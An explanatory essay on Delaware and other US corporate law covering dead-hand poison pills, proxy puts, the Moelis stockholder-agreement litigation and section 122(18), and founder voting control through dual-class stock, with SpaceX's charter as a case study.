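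Jacobs, who also heard this case, accepted that stockholders might sell too cheaply because they did not know what Quickturn was worth. He still found the six-month clause disproportionate under *Unocal*. On appeal, Holland based his ruling on section 141(a), which requires any limit on the board's authority to appear in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained no such limit. The clause restricted only one power for six months, but that power affected a possible sale of the whole company.

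Holland added that the clause would prevent new directors from fulfilling their fiduciary duties. If a sale to Mentor became best for stockholders in the second month, the directors would have a duty to pursue it but could not redeem the pill. By the end of the trial, Mentor already owned or had been offered more than 51% of the shares. Quickturn announced a deal with another company, Cadence Design Systems, while the appeal was pending.

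In *Quickturn*, the court went further than the Toll Brothers ruling and struck down a no-hand clause. Under such a clause, neither the old directors nor the new ones can redeem the pill, so the objection that some directors have more authority than others does not apply. The court still held the clause unlawful because it took authority away from the board as a whole.

### Could a charter include a dead hand?

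Both decisions depended on the absence of a dead-hand clause from the companies' charters. Carmody's lawyers argued at the hearing that the statute would forbid such a clause even in a charter, but Jacobs refused to consider the point because they had raised it too late, and *Quickturn* did not settle the question.

A founder could rely on the wording of section 141(a), which allows a charter to give the board's powers and duties to other people. On that reading, a charter could give named directors the power to redeem a pill, along with the duty to use that power loyally. Opponents would answer that directors who hold special powers must be elected by stockholders, while Continuing Directors approve their own successors. They could also cite Strine's refusal in *Rohe* to let a charter guarantee directors their seats. They would argue that owners who cannot guarantee a director a seat in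 the charter should not be able to make the vote against that director useless.

Even if such a clause were valid, a listed company would need its stockholders' approval to add one, and investors who hope for a takeover offer have good reason to vote against it. A founder who owns the whole company can avoid that vote by writing the clause into the charter before selling any shares.

Suppose Vera did this at Larkspur, and the other owners later use their 600 votes to elect a new board. The new board cannot redeem the pill, but it can propose a charter amendment that deletes the clause, and 501 votes would normally pass it. To prevent this, Vera would also need the charter to require two thirds of the votes for that amendment, which is more than the other owners have.

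Whether a charter may contain a dead-hand clause also matters for clauses that a board adopts on its own. If it may, a board-adopted clause would arguably be only voidable under *Moelis*, and could survive if nobody sued in time. A stockholder who sued promptly could still rely on the 1998 rulings.

### New York, Georgia and Pennsylvania

A New York court was the first to rule on a dead-hand pill. In 1988 the Bank of New York was trying to take over Irving Bank and had started a proxy contest. About a month into the contest, Irving's board changed its pill so that a new board not approved by the incumbents could redeem it only in limited circumstances, such as when holders of two thirds of the shares had elected the new directors, or when nobody had proposed a merger in connection with the election.

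Cahn (1988), in *Bank of New York Co. v. Irving Bank Corp*, blocked the change to Irving's poison pill. New York law, like Delaware's, required restrictions on the board to be in the charter, and Irving's were not. The judge was most troubled that the clause was "selective in the deprivation". Incumbents re-elected with 51% of the votes kept the power to redeem the pill, but challengers who won with the same 51% did not get it. The New York statute was also stricter than Delaware's about charter restrictions. It required the consent of every founder or every shareholder and did not allow such restrictions at companies listed on a stock exchange, so a company like Irving could not have solved the problem by amending its charter.

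Georgia law led to the opposite result. In 1997 Invacare, which made equipment for home health care, bid for Healthdyne Technologies, a Georgia company that made products for breathing and sleep disorders. Healthdyne's board rejected a series of offers that rose from $12.50 to $15 a share. Its pill could be redeemed only if at least one continuing director approved, so a board made up only of Invacare's nominees could not have removed it.

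Cooper (1997) upheld the dead-hand clause in *Invacare Corp. v. Healthdyne Technologies, Inc.*, relying on a Georgia statute that gives directors "sole discretion" over the terms of a rights plan and does not require those terms to be in the charter. Other Georgia takeover laws also gave continuing directors a special role, which suggested that the legislature did not object to the idea. The judge found that the clause did not interfere with voting, because stockholders could still elect whomever they liked. That is true, but it does not address the practical problem Jacobs identified a year later, which is that the new directors could not accept the bid.

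Invacare had also proposed a bylaw requiring the board to delete the clause. Cooper held the bylaw invalid because stockholders could not take away a discretion that the statute gave to directors. His ruling left Healthdyne's stockholders with no way to remove the clause themselves. Their remaining protection was the directors' fiduciary duty, but Invacare had argued that such clauses were always unlawful, not that these directors had acted disloyally.

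The Pennsylvania case involved AMP, the world's largest maker of electronic connectors. In August 1998 the industrial company AlliedSignal offered $44.50 a share for AMP, a bid worth $9.8 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *AlliedSignal Loses Round in Fight for AMP*. AlliedSignal planned to enlarge AMP's board from 11 members to 28 and fill the 17 new seats with its own directors and executives. In response, AMP's board amended its pill so that if AlliedSignal's nominees took the majority, nobody could redeem or amend the pill until it expired in November 1999, according to AMP Incorporated's *Rule 13E-1 Statement* (1998).

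This was a no-hand clause like Quickturn's, but it could last more than a year. Judge James Giles upheld it in October 1998, finding that the directors had the power to adopt it and had not breached their duties. Martin Lipton called most of the ruling "peculiar to Pennsylvania law" in *The AMP Decision* (Lipton, 1998), a memo to his law firm's clients. He was not opposed to pills, having recommended Household's to its board fourteen years earlier.

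Giles also worried that AlliedSignal's executives would have divided loyalties on AMP's board. He stopped the campaign until each nominee stated that their duty as an AMP director would be to AMP alone. AlliedSignal appealed this injunction and lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AlliedSignal Appeal in AMP Bid Fails*. The Third Circuit's later decision in *Amp Incorporated v. Alliedsignal Corporation* (1999) concerned shareholders' voting rights, not the pill.

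The Georgia and Pennsylvania decisions are weaker authority than *Quickturn* because both came from federal trial judges applying state law, and a state's own supreme court has the final word on what its law means. Still, the Georgia decision has a clear basis in the words "sole discretion" in Georgia's statute, which have no equivalent in Delaware law.

### Don't boards bind their successors all the time?

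In *Dead Hand and No Hand Pills*, law professor Stephen Bainbridge objected to the *Quickturn* decision. He pointed out that boards often bind future directors. A company may promise a lender not to pledge its assets to anyone else, agree to repay bonds if control changes hands, or agree not to seek other offers while a merger is pending. Bainbridge saw a pill as another commitment of this kind, intended to get a higher price or keep the company independent. He found no clear line between the clause in *Quickturn* and these other commitments, and feared that the decision put them in doubt. He thought the judges should have asked whether the directors had met their fiduciary duties.

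Irving Bank had made a similar argument ten years earlier. Cahn replied that a company could not do business if its board had no power to sign long-term contracts. An ordinary loan binds the old directors and their successors equally. But even a contract would be unlawful if it could be canceled only by the board that signed it or by a board elected by two thirds of the votes, unless the charter allowed this.

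That reply works well against dead-hand clauses but less well against no-hand clauses, which prevent everyone from redeeming the pill. Holland relied instead on how important a sale of the company is to its stockholders. Bainbridge has a good answer to this, which is that a promise not to look for other offers also restricts a board during a sale.

Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor, had offered a better test in a 1997 essay, before either Delaware case. Regan summarised his analysis, and Jacobs relied on it heavily. Gordon considered how a clause affected the vote, as well as the board's statutory power and fiduciary duties. He objected to structures that made voting useless or turned it against the voters' own wishes. Quickturn's clause fits that description, even though it treated all directors alike, because it applied only after stockholders had elected a new majority, and only to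 a buyer who had supported the winners. A normal promise to a lender or merger partner applies whoever wins the next election, and the company gets something in return.

Some cases in between are difficult. When DeSoto faced a takeover, its directors changed the company's pension plans so that nobody could end them or cut benefits for five years after a change of control the incumbents had not approved. The promise benefited employees, but it depended on who controlled the company. In 1991 Chancellor Allen criticised the clause because it treated anyone the stockholders elected without the board's nomination as an enemy. Larkspur's loan, which the bank may call in if Vera leaves, raises a similar problem.

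Bainbridge was right that section 141(a) alone does not separate harmful commitments from useful ones. His preferred approach would have led to the same result in *Quickturn*, since Jacobs had already found the clause disproportionate. But stockholders would have to pay for a trial each time another board tried such a clause, just to find out whether their vote counted. The Supreme Court's firm rule therefore seems better for clauses that apply only after stockholders replace the board. Delaware's legislature has since enacted section 122(18), which authorises many contracts that restrict boards and may allow some dead-hand terms to return.

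### The Williams pill

A pill that any board can redeem may still be unlawful if it prevents stockholders from organising. In March 2020, as the pandemic and turmoil in oil markets pushed down its share price, the energy company Williams adopted a one-year pill with a 5% trigger. Only 2% of the pills its financial adviser identified had triggers below 10%. The directors voted for the pill before seeing a draft.

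The pill also counted investors as a single buyer if they acted in parallel to influence the company, even without an agreement. If two investors each acted in parallel with a third, it combined all three investors' shares, even if the first two didn't know of each other. The company's directors and officers were exempt.

Vice Chancellor McCormick struck down the whole pill in February 2021. *Delaware Chancery Court Invalidates “Anti-Activist” Poison Pill*, by Marks-Esterman, Wolosky and Freedman, describes the ruling in detail but is not neutral, since Wolosky was a lead plaintiff. The directors admitted that they were not responding to any particular investor. One testified that the pill was meant to protect the board and management from all forms of stockholder activism during the pandemic.

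McCormick held that activism in general is not a threat that justifies a defence under *Unocal*. She also rejected vague fears that investors would distract managers or look for quick profits. The board's best argument was that an investor could secretly build a large stake, because federal rules allowed ten days after passing 5% to disclose the holding. McCormick assumed that this concern was legitimate but found the pill far too extreme a response.

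She considered the rule on acting in parallel the worst part of the plan. The board could decide whether a conversation between stockholders counted as acting in parallel, so they had reason to avoid talking to one another. The rule could discourage them from organising a campaign to replace the directors, even if the board never triggered the pill.

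## Can a contract tie the hands of future boards?

A Delaware company can now give up much of its board's freedom in a contract with a stockholder. In 2024 the Court of Chancery held that broad promises of this kind were void unless they were in the charter. The legislature authorised them a few months later, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court made older promises very hard to challenge. Judges have been stricter about loan terms that penalise stockholders for electing a new board.

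### Proxy puts

A proxy put is a term in a loan or bond that lets lenders demand early repayment if stockholders replace most of the board with people the old directors did not approve. Lenders have a fair reason to want one, since new directors may take risks the old ones would not. But incumbents can use it to warn stockholders that a vote for the challengers will cause a cash crisis.

When two investors tried to win seats on Amylin Pharmaceuticals' board in 2009, the company had $575 million of bonds with a proxy put. In *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin*, Vice Chancellor Lamb held that the directors could approve the challengers for the purposes of the bonds and still urge stockholders to vote against them, as long as the directors concluded in good faith that the challengers would not seriously harm the company or its stockholders. Approval would bind the bondholders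 and prevent the put from taking effect.

Amylin's directors did not know about the term when they approved the bonds. They had asked their lawyers whether the documents contained anything unusual, and the lawyers said no. Lamb found this careful enough, but warned boards to look out for such terms in future. He said a put the directors could never switch off would need a much stronger justification, such as extraordinarily valuable benefits that the company could not get otherwise.

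Chancellor Strine limited the directors' choice further in *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy* (2013). The hedge fund TPG-Axon wanted to replace the whole board of SandRidge, an oil and gas company. If TPG-Axon won without the board's approval, holders of $4.3 billion in bonds could sell them back to the company at 101% of face value. The directors warned stockholders about this, although the bonds were trading above that price, so few holders would have wanted to sell.

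Strine applied the *Unocal* test and held that directors may withhold approval only if the challengers pose a real danger to the company or its creditors, for example because they are known looters or have announced a plan that would leave the company unable to repay its debts. A belief that the incumbents would run the company better was not enough. He barred SandRidge's directors from campaigning against TPG-Axon until they approved its candidates.

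Under a dead-hand proxy put, anyone who joins the board because of an actual or threatened election contest counts as unapproved, even if the incumbent directors want to approve them. Healthways, a company that ran health programmes, accepted such a term from a group of banks led by SunTrust in 2012, while its stockholders were pressing for changes to the board. In 2014 Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss a stockholder's claims that the directors had breached their duties by agreeing to the term and that SunTrust had knowingly helped them do so.

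Although the Healthways ruling was preliminary and the parties settled, it gave lenders a reason to be careful. A bank that bargains at arm's length is rarely liable for a borrower's breach of duty, but the 2009 *Amylin* ruling had already put SunTrust on notice that such terms could interfere with elections. The stockholder also did not have to wait for a contest before suing, because the put could already discourage people from starting one.

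### The founder's agreement at Moelis

Kenneth Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. A dual-class share structure gave him 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The company also signed a stockholder agreement with entities he controlled. His rights under the agreement would last as long as he met a condition tied to his Class B stock, even if he sold shares and his voting power shrank.

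The agreement required the board to get his written consent before it took any of eighteen kinds of action. These included:

- borrowing or investing more than $20 million;
- appointing or removing senior officers;
- adopting the annual budget or paying a dividend;
- merging the company, or amending its charter or bylaws;
- adopting a poison pill;
- starting or settling an important lawsuit;
- changing the company's name or its financial year.

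The board also had to recommend his candidates to stockholders, replace any who left with another of his choices, and have no more than eleven members.

A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, bought shares in Moelis & Company in November 2014 and challenged the agreement in March 2023. The company argued that the fund had waited too long. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, rejected that defence on 12 February 2024. He reasoned that a delay in suing cannot make a void act valid, and that the terms were void if they broke the statute. Eleven days later he ruled that many of them broke it, because they conflicted with the board's authority under section 141(a).

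Laster relied on *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), under which an agreement is unlawful if it very substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own judgment on management matters. He distinguished ordinary commercial contracts with outsiders from contracts that rearrange who governs the company. He then considered the eighteen consent rights together and concluded that with them in place "the Board is not really a board".

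The duty to recommend Moelis's candidates also conflicted with the directors' duty to be honest with stockholders, because it could make them recommend someone they opposed. They might usually agree with him, but he would need to enforce the clause only when they disagreed. Laster accepted that the company could probably have put much of the agreement in its charter. He later struck down similar terms at two other companies, BRP and N-able.

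### Section 122(18) and its limits

The first *Moelis* rulings were among those that led companies to consider leaving Delaware, according to Cooley. The Delaware General Assembly responded in less than five months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law. The governor signed it on 17 July.

Under the new section, a company may promise a current or future stockholder that it will not do something, that it will get someone's consent before acting, or that its board will act in a particular way. Section 141(a) no longer prevents such promises. The people whose consent the company needs may include named stockholders or directors, and the stockholder who receives the promise does not need to own a minimum number of shares. From 1 August 2024 the section covered both old and new contracts, except those already in litigation,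 such as Moelis's.

The legislature set several limits:

- The company must get something in return, and the board decides the minimum. A stockholder's promise to do something, or not to do it, can be enough.
- A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful in one. But a term does not fail just because the statute gives the board power over the same decision.
- A charter can forbid the company from making these contracts.
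- The contract can bind the company, but section 122(18) does not authorise penalties against directors who break its promises.
- Any vote the statute requires must still take place. A company that has promised to merge cannot do so if its stockholders vote no.
- Directors, officers and controlling stockholders keep their fiduciary duties, both when the company signs the contract and when it decides whether to perform it.

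The last limit is the most important for owners, because it lets a court still set aside a contract that directors signed to protect themselves. It is also the most expensive to use, because a stockholder who could once have pointed to the wording of section 141(a) may now have to prove what the directors knew and why they acted.

Section 122(18) also gives companies no new power to hand over management. A contract that empowers an officer or outside agent to act for the company is still subject to section 141(a). Suppose the supplier of an AI system wants to run Larkspur Freight, the invented company that Vera founded. Buying a share would not bring a management contract within section 122(18). The supplier might instead ask Larkspur to promise, as part of the share purchase, not to change systems without its consent. A judge would then have to decide whether the supplier was really bargaining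 as a stockholder, since section 122(18) covers only contracts made in that capacity.

### The Supreme Court's reversal

On 20 January 2026 all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor. They held only that the pension fund had sued too late, and wrote that they "offer no opinion" on whether the Moelis terms were valid.

The justices first decided that the terms were voidable at worst. They relied on *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), in which a company gave two days' notice of a meeting when its bylaws required ten. Because the company could have given proper notice, the meeting's decisions were only voidable. Moelis & Company could likewise have put its founder's rights in the charter, since Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit directors' powers in almost any way that does not break a mandatory rule or settled public policy.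 The fund had to show that there was no lawful way to grant these rights, and it failed to do so.

The defence of laches can defeat a challenge to a voidable act when the challenger delays unreasonably and the delay harms the other side. The justices used the three-year time limit for similar legal claims as a guide to what was reasonable, counting from the signing in 2014. The fund argued that an unlawful agreement does a new wrong every day it remains in force. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the justices replied that a single past act may have "ongoing effects" without becoming a new wrong each day.

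The justices also presumed that the delay had harmed the company. They gave weight to the fact that the company had disclosed the terms in its prospectus and repeatedly afterwards, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The fund's lawyers lost the $6 million fee that the lower court had awarded them.

*Nevins* gives only weak support for such a broad rule, as Laster later pointed out in *Dollens*. The company in *Nevins* had skipped a formality, which stockholders can waive. The complaint against Moelis was substantive, because the founder's rights took decisions away from the board.

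The fund had a good answer to the charter comparison, which it called the "Dead-Hand Problem". The company could not change the agreement without the founder's consent, while the law always leaves some way to amend a charter. The justices did not address this directly. Laster thought the fund was technically correct, but noted that a charter can come close to the same result by requiring the consent of a special class of stock, or even a unanimous vote, for any amendment.

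That reply is convincing for Moelis, whose founder had almost all the votes when the company went public. It is less convincing for a company that already has outside owners. A board can sign a contract on its own, but it needs a stockholder vote to amend the charter, and the owners might refuse. The new test seems to require only that the company had the legal power to make the amendment, even if nobody would have voted for it. In a similar example from Laster, a company splits its stock by a method that requires a vote, fails to win the vote, and then defends the split on the ground that another method would not have required one.

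### BRP and Goosehead

On 7 May 2026 the Supreme Court applied *Moelis* to the agreement at BRP, an insurance broker. Wagner, the stockholder who had sued, conceded that the terms were only voidable, and she lost because of her delay. But BRP had changed parts of the agreement after she sued. The justices allowed her lawyers to seek a fee for that benefit because her claim had been sound under the law when she filed it.

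Goosehead Insurance had settled a similar case. The founders and other early owners had sold enough shares to lose their majority, but the company still needed their consent to hire or dismiss its top officers. In September 2022 it made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the shares fell more than 21% in a day. A stockholder, Mickey Dollens, then sued. Under the settlement, which Laster approved on 30 June 2026, the early owners gave up that veto.

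The early owners kept vetoes over mergers, large share issues and charter amendments. The board can now override these vetoes, but only if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require it to. They can challenge that decision in court, so the directors have less freedom than an ordinary board.

Laster also read *Moelis* broadly. In his view, a judge no longer has to add up the effect of many consent rights or ask how detailed the control is. He saw no sign that any core of board power is beyond a charter's reach. If a charter can make directors recommend candidates they oppose, he reasoned, it can also narrow their fiduciary duties. Another judge could read the decision more cautiously, because the justices expressly declined to say whether the terms were valid. The legislature had not amended section 122(18) by July 2026, according to the history note in the Delaware Code.

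### Could dead-hand pills come back?

The Delaware Supreme Court struck down Quickturn's poison pill clause in 1998 because it conflicted with section 141(a). In June 2024, the law professor Brian Quinn suggested that the legislature might have revived the dead-hand pill, because section 122(18) applies despite section 141(a). Jenkins (2024) quoted his argument in *Delaware Amendments*, a post for merger lawyers.

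Quinn imagined a board having the company promise some of its directors, who also own shares, that it wouldn't redeem its poison pill without their consent. Stockholders could vote these directors out, but the promise would survive because the directors hold it as stockholders. This also weakens an objection that had succeeded against Toll Brothers, that only a charter can give some directors more power than others.

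The legislature had tried to rule this out. In its official explanation of the bill, it said that *Quickturn* and Toll Brothers would have the same outcome under the new law, because a company receives nothing in return when it gives stockholders rights under a pill. Laster doubted this reasoning. In a LinkedIn post quoted in a second *Delaware Amendments* (2024) post by Jenkins, he noted that the agent who administers a pill expects to be paid, and asked why a company could not put the dead-hand term in a separate governance agreement.

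His second point is stronger. An investor might pay $10 million for new shares on condition that the board never redeems the pill without the investor's consent. The company would have received something in return, so the legislature's explanation would not cover the case.

Jenkins replied that directors who signed such an agreement would probably still breach their fiduciary duties. He overstated the support from Toll Brothers, where the judge had only let that claim proceed, but the same judge found Quickturn's six-month clause disproportionate after a trial. Laster answered with a passage from *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that a contract displaces fiduciary claims when it expressly covers the dispute. *Nemec* is a poor guide here because the plaintiffs held their shares under the contract in question, whereas ordinary stockholders would not be parties to a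 private agreement about a pill.

The term faces two other obstacles. First, it must be one that a charter could lawfully contain, and no court has settled whether a charter can include a dead hand provision. Laster's broad reading of *Moelis* makes it more likely that a charter can. Second, new directors might redeem the pill anyway and leave the company to pay damages. A stockholder who had just received a high price for their shares would struggle to prove a loss, but stockholders might ask a court to block the redemption before it happened.

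Timing would probably decide many cases. A board that signed such an agreement during a takeover fight would have to justify it under *Unocal*, and would probably lose. A founder who arranged it before taking the company public would be in a much better position, because there would be no bidder to block and later investors could read the terms before buying.

### Three years to sue

After *Moelis*, a stockholder generally has three years from signing to argue that a voidable term is invalid on its face, meaning unlawful however the company uses it. Once that period ends, a stockholder can still challenge a particular use of the term, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) notes. The time limit matters more for terms outside section 122(18), such as a promise for which the company received nothing, than for agreements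 the section covers, which are largely safe from facial challenges as soon as the company signs them.

Suppose that in March 2027 Larkspur's board promises Vera, for nothing in return, that it will never replace the route-planning system without her consent. The company discloses the promise, and nobody objects because the system works well. By April 2030 a facial challenge would probably come too late, even from someone who bought shares the week before. If the system fails in 2032 and Vera refuses consent, a stockholder could still sue over her refusal. But the judge would examine the facts of that dispute, and Larkspur would have to keep using the failing system in the meantime unless the court stepped in quickly.

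There is a good argument for letting old defects lapse. The chief executive of STAAR Surgical guaranteed the company's debts in exchange for preferred stock that carried voting control. In 1991, the Delaware Supreme Court held that stock void because the board had not completed the formal steps for creating it. He also lost the common stock he had received in exchange for the preferred, even though he had taken on the risk. Laster thinks the case would come out differently today, because the company could have issued the stock properly.

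James Janison, a lawyer writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, defends the older rule, under which a term that violated the statute was void. He says it discouraged lawyers from drafting doubtful terms and hoping nobody would sue in time. He also describes a timing problem for stockholders who challenge bylaws. Because no election contest was under way, the Court of Chancery in 2025 dismissed a claim that directors had adopted a bylaw unfairly. But a stockholder who waits for a contest before suing may miss the three-year deadline for a facial challenge.

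## When may a founder hold voting control for ever?

A founder can keep voting control of an American company permanently if the charter gives the founder's shares extra votes before the company sells shares to the public. Delaware and Texas both allow this, and no federal rule sets an end date. Once a company is listed, the stock exchanges stop it from taking votes away from people who already own shares. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, already had shares with extra votes when it first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Under its charter, nobody can remove Musk from office without the consent of the holders of a class of shares that he controls.

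### Control with one eleventh of the shares

A company with dual-class stock has two kinds of shares that usually pay the same dividends but carry different numbers of votes. Typically the public buys Class A shares, with one vote each, and the founder holds Class B shares, with ten votes each. A Class B share normally converts into a Class A share when the founder sells it, so the buyer does not get the extra votes.

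Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's votes are then in proportion to *k* × *f*, and everyone else's to 1 − *f*. The founder has a majority when:

*k* × *f* > 1 − *f*, which means *f* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes, 4.8% is enough. With three, the founder needs just over one quarter, the threshold that mattered in *Bushell v Faith*.

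Vera, the founder of the invented company Larkspur Freight, owns 400 of its 1,000 shares, so the other owners can outvote her. If her shares carried ten votes each, she would have 4,000 votes to their 600. She could then sell 309 shares and still win by 910 votes to 909. If she instead kept all 400, Larkspur could issue 3,399 new one-vote shares and she would still win by one vote. Larkspur could issue any number of non-voting shares without affecting her majority.

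Her control would still have a limit, because it would end if her stake fell below one eleventh. SpaceX's charter largely removes that limit.

### One share, one vote

Before the mid-1800s, American legislatures granted company charters one at a time, and Bainbridge found that many charters gave each shareholder one vote, however many shares they owned. One vote per share later became the norm, and the New York Stock Exchange required it of the companies it listed.

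In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The New York Stock Exchange held off enforcing its rule against unequal votes because it did not want to lose one of its largest companies to competitors that would list such firms. It then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to relax the rule. The SEC instead adopted Rule 19c-4 in July 1988, which barred exchanges from listing a company that nullified, restricted or disproportionately reduced the votes of its existing shareholders. By then one in nine companies on the American Stock Exchange had adopted such a plan, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

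The Business Roundtable, an association of 200 large corporations, sued the SEC. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Hears Arguments on SEC Voting Rights Rule* reported that the group argued the states regulate how companies govern themselves, while the SEC relied on its duty to protect public investors. Judge Stephen Williams struck down the rule in the D.C. Circuit's *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990). He held that Congress had given the SEC power over what companies disclose and how they ask for votes, but had left it to the states to regulate how many votes a share carries.

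The ruling limited the SEC, but the exchanges could still set their own standards. In 1994 the main exchanges agreed on a policy very close to the rule the court had struck down. Under that policy, a listed company may not disproportionately reduce the votes of its existing shareholders, for example by creating a new class with extra votes. But a company may have unequal votes when it first lists, and it can usually issue more shares of a high-vote class it already has.

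Musk floated a dual-class structure for Tesla, but the policy was an obstacle because Tesla was already public with a single class of shares. Fortune (2026) reported in February that SpaceX was considering the same idea. SpaceX was still private when it began doing so, and therefore didn't face that obstacle.

The distinction makes sense because investors at a first offering can read the terms and pay less for shares with weak votes, or not buy them. Existing shareholders have already paid for votes that a later change would take away. But the policy is weaker than a statute because the exchange's main sanction is to delist the company.

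### Why owner approval mattered in *Williams v. Geier*

Delaware law is more permissive about changes to the voting rights of existing shares. Cincinnati Milacron, a machine-tool maker, amended its charter in 1986 to give every share ten votes. A share that changed hands dropped to one vote until its new owner had held it for three years. The Geier family and its allies, who held just over half the stock, would lose control more slowly if they sold shares, and a hostile buyer would have to wait three years for full votes.

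A minority stockholder, Josephine Williams, argued that the plan entrenched the family. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the plan in *Williams v. Geier* (1996), mainly because a fully informed majority of the stockholders had approved it. The *Unocal* and *Blasius* tests did not apply, because the board had only proposed the amendment and had not adopted it alone. The court also noted that the plan applied the same terms to every share.

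The family had enough votes to pass the amendment, and the court did not require a separate majority of the other stockholders, so they were bound by a decision of the people who gained most from it. The exchanges' policy now expressly bars listed companies from adopting this type of plan, in which votes depend on how long someone has held a share. An exchange's rule can therefore restrict a public company more than Delaware law does.

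### The clause that protects Musk

SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and bought xAI, the maker of the Grok AI models, in February 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus filed on 3 June, offered the public Class A shares with one vote each at an expected price of $135. Musk held nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX announced that it had sold the Class A shares at that price and that the underwriters had used their full option to buy more. On the prospectus's figures, this left Musk with about 82.3% of the votes and 46% of the shares.

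That 46% includes 1.3 billion shares Musk has not yet earned but can already vote. He will earn a billion of them only if SpaceX founds a colony of at least a million people on Mars and its market value passes a series of targets rising to $7.5 trillion. The remaining shares depend on market value and on huge data centres in space. Without the unearned shares, he would still have about 40% of the stock and 78% of the votes.

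Under SpaceX's Texas charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Both classes vote together on the other three, so Musk can choose all eight.

The charter provides that Musk, "if willing", shall be chairman and chief executive. Removing him from either job or from the board requires a majority of the Class B votes, plus any required board approval. Musk held about 91.6% of that class after the offering. Changing the clause also requires a Class B majority, so nobody can remove Musk without his agreement.

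SpaceX's clause takes away the board's power to dismiss the founder as chief executive. "This provision is not common," the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Founders with voting control usually rely on their power to replace the board. The directors of such a company could still dismiss the founder as chief executive, and someone else could run the company and look into what had gone wrong until the founder replaced the directors and got the job back.

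The right to elect most of the board will matter more if Musk sells shares. It lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, and whoever holds most of that class controls it. According to the prospectus's figures, other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could sell down to about 3.6% of the company and still choose five of the eight directors. He would lose his majority in votes of all shareholders much earlier, at about 12%. That threshold would be one eleventh if all the other owners had one vote a share, but some of them also have ten.

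SpaceX can also raise money without diluting anyone's votes by issuing Class C shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Its charter authorises ten billion of these shares, and none were outstanding after the offering.

### Selling, giving away and inheriting the votes

An ordinary sale turns a Class B share into a Class A share, so Musk cannot sell his control to an outsider along with his shares. A lender may take Class B shares as security for a loan, but the shares lose their extra votes if the lender seizes them. If SpaceX is sold, every class must receive the same price per share, although Class B holders may get replacement shares with more votes per share.

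The shares keep their ten votes, however, if they pass to a spouse, ex-spouse, parent, grandparent, descendant or sibling, or to a sibling's descendants. The same is true if they pass to certain family companies and non-profits, or to trusts run by relatives or professional trustees. A trust may serve a "noncharitable purpose" chosen by the original holder. Each recipient can pass the shares on under the same rules, so the votes can move down the generations without ever expiring.

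The charter has no sunset, either after a number of years or on Musk's death. The clause that protects his jobs names only him, so it will have no effect after he dies. But his heirs or trustees could keep the Class B shares and go on electing most of the board. If they disagreed, their control would be less secure than his, because there might be no single heir with a majority of the class. A divorce could also split the votes.

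SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk and the people and entities allowed to receive his Class B shares. If other holders sell their Class B shares, those shares become Class A and Musk's proportion of Class B rises.

### What section 141(k) would allow in Delaware

Delaware would allow most of this. A Delaware charter could use section 141(k)'s exception for directors elected by a class to give the Class B holders almost the same control over five of the eight seats.

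The difference is in who can remove a director for cause. Under Strine's reading in *Rohe*, the other voting stockholders can take part, while SpaceX's charter leaves the decision to Class B alone. This makes no practical difference while Musk has 82% of all votes, but it would if he sold down to 10% of the shares. The other owners could then outvote him and remove him for fraud in Delaware, but not under SpaceX's charter, because he would still have most of the Class B votes. Texas law allows this because a charter can generally override its rule on removing directors.

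*Rohe* also casts doubt on the promise that Musk "shall" be chairman. The chairman sits on the board, so Musk would have to win election each year, though his own Class B votes would be enough to elect him.

A Delaware charter could probably protect the founder's job as chief executive too, given the court's broad reading in *Moelis* of a charter's power to limit the board. It is uncertain whether a charter could give one class of stock a veto over removing a director whom all the stockholders elect together. The founder would rely on section 102(b)(4), which lets a charter require a larger vote of a class than the statute does. The other owners would reply that section 141(k) lets that director be removed by a majority of everyone entitled to elect him or her.

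Texas differs more from Delaware on charter changes. SpaceX's charter uses a Texas option to remove most of the separate class votes that protect shareholders in Delaware, but Class B keeps a veto over changes to its own rights. If the board proposed an amendment that harmed Class A, Musk could therefore pass it with his own votes. If the amendment reduced the votes of existing Class A shares, the exchange's policy would be the main obstacle.

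### How Texas limits lawsuits and proposals

When shareholders cannot vote a controller out, they depend more on the courts. SpaceX's bylaws allow a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, only if those suing own at least 3% of the shares. Delaware law has no such minimum. At the offering price, 3% is about $53 billion of stock. The prospectus names only two holders with that much, Musk and a group of funds run by Antonio Gracias, whom the Class B shareholders put on the board. Smaller investors can combine their holdings to reach 3%, but a great many would have to join.

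A suit that gets past this threshold must meet a high standard of proof. Texas law presumes that directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith, with proper information and in the company's interest. To win, a shareholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act outside the company's powers.

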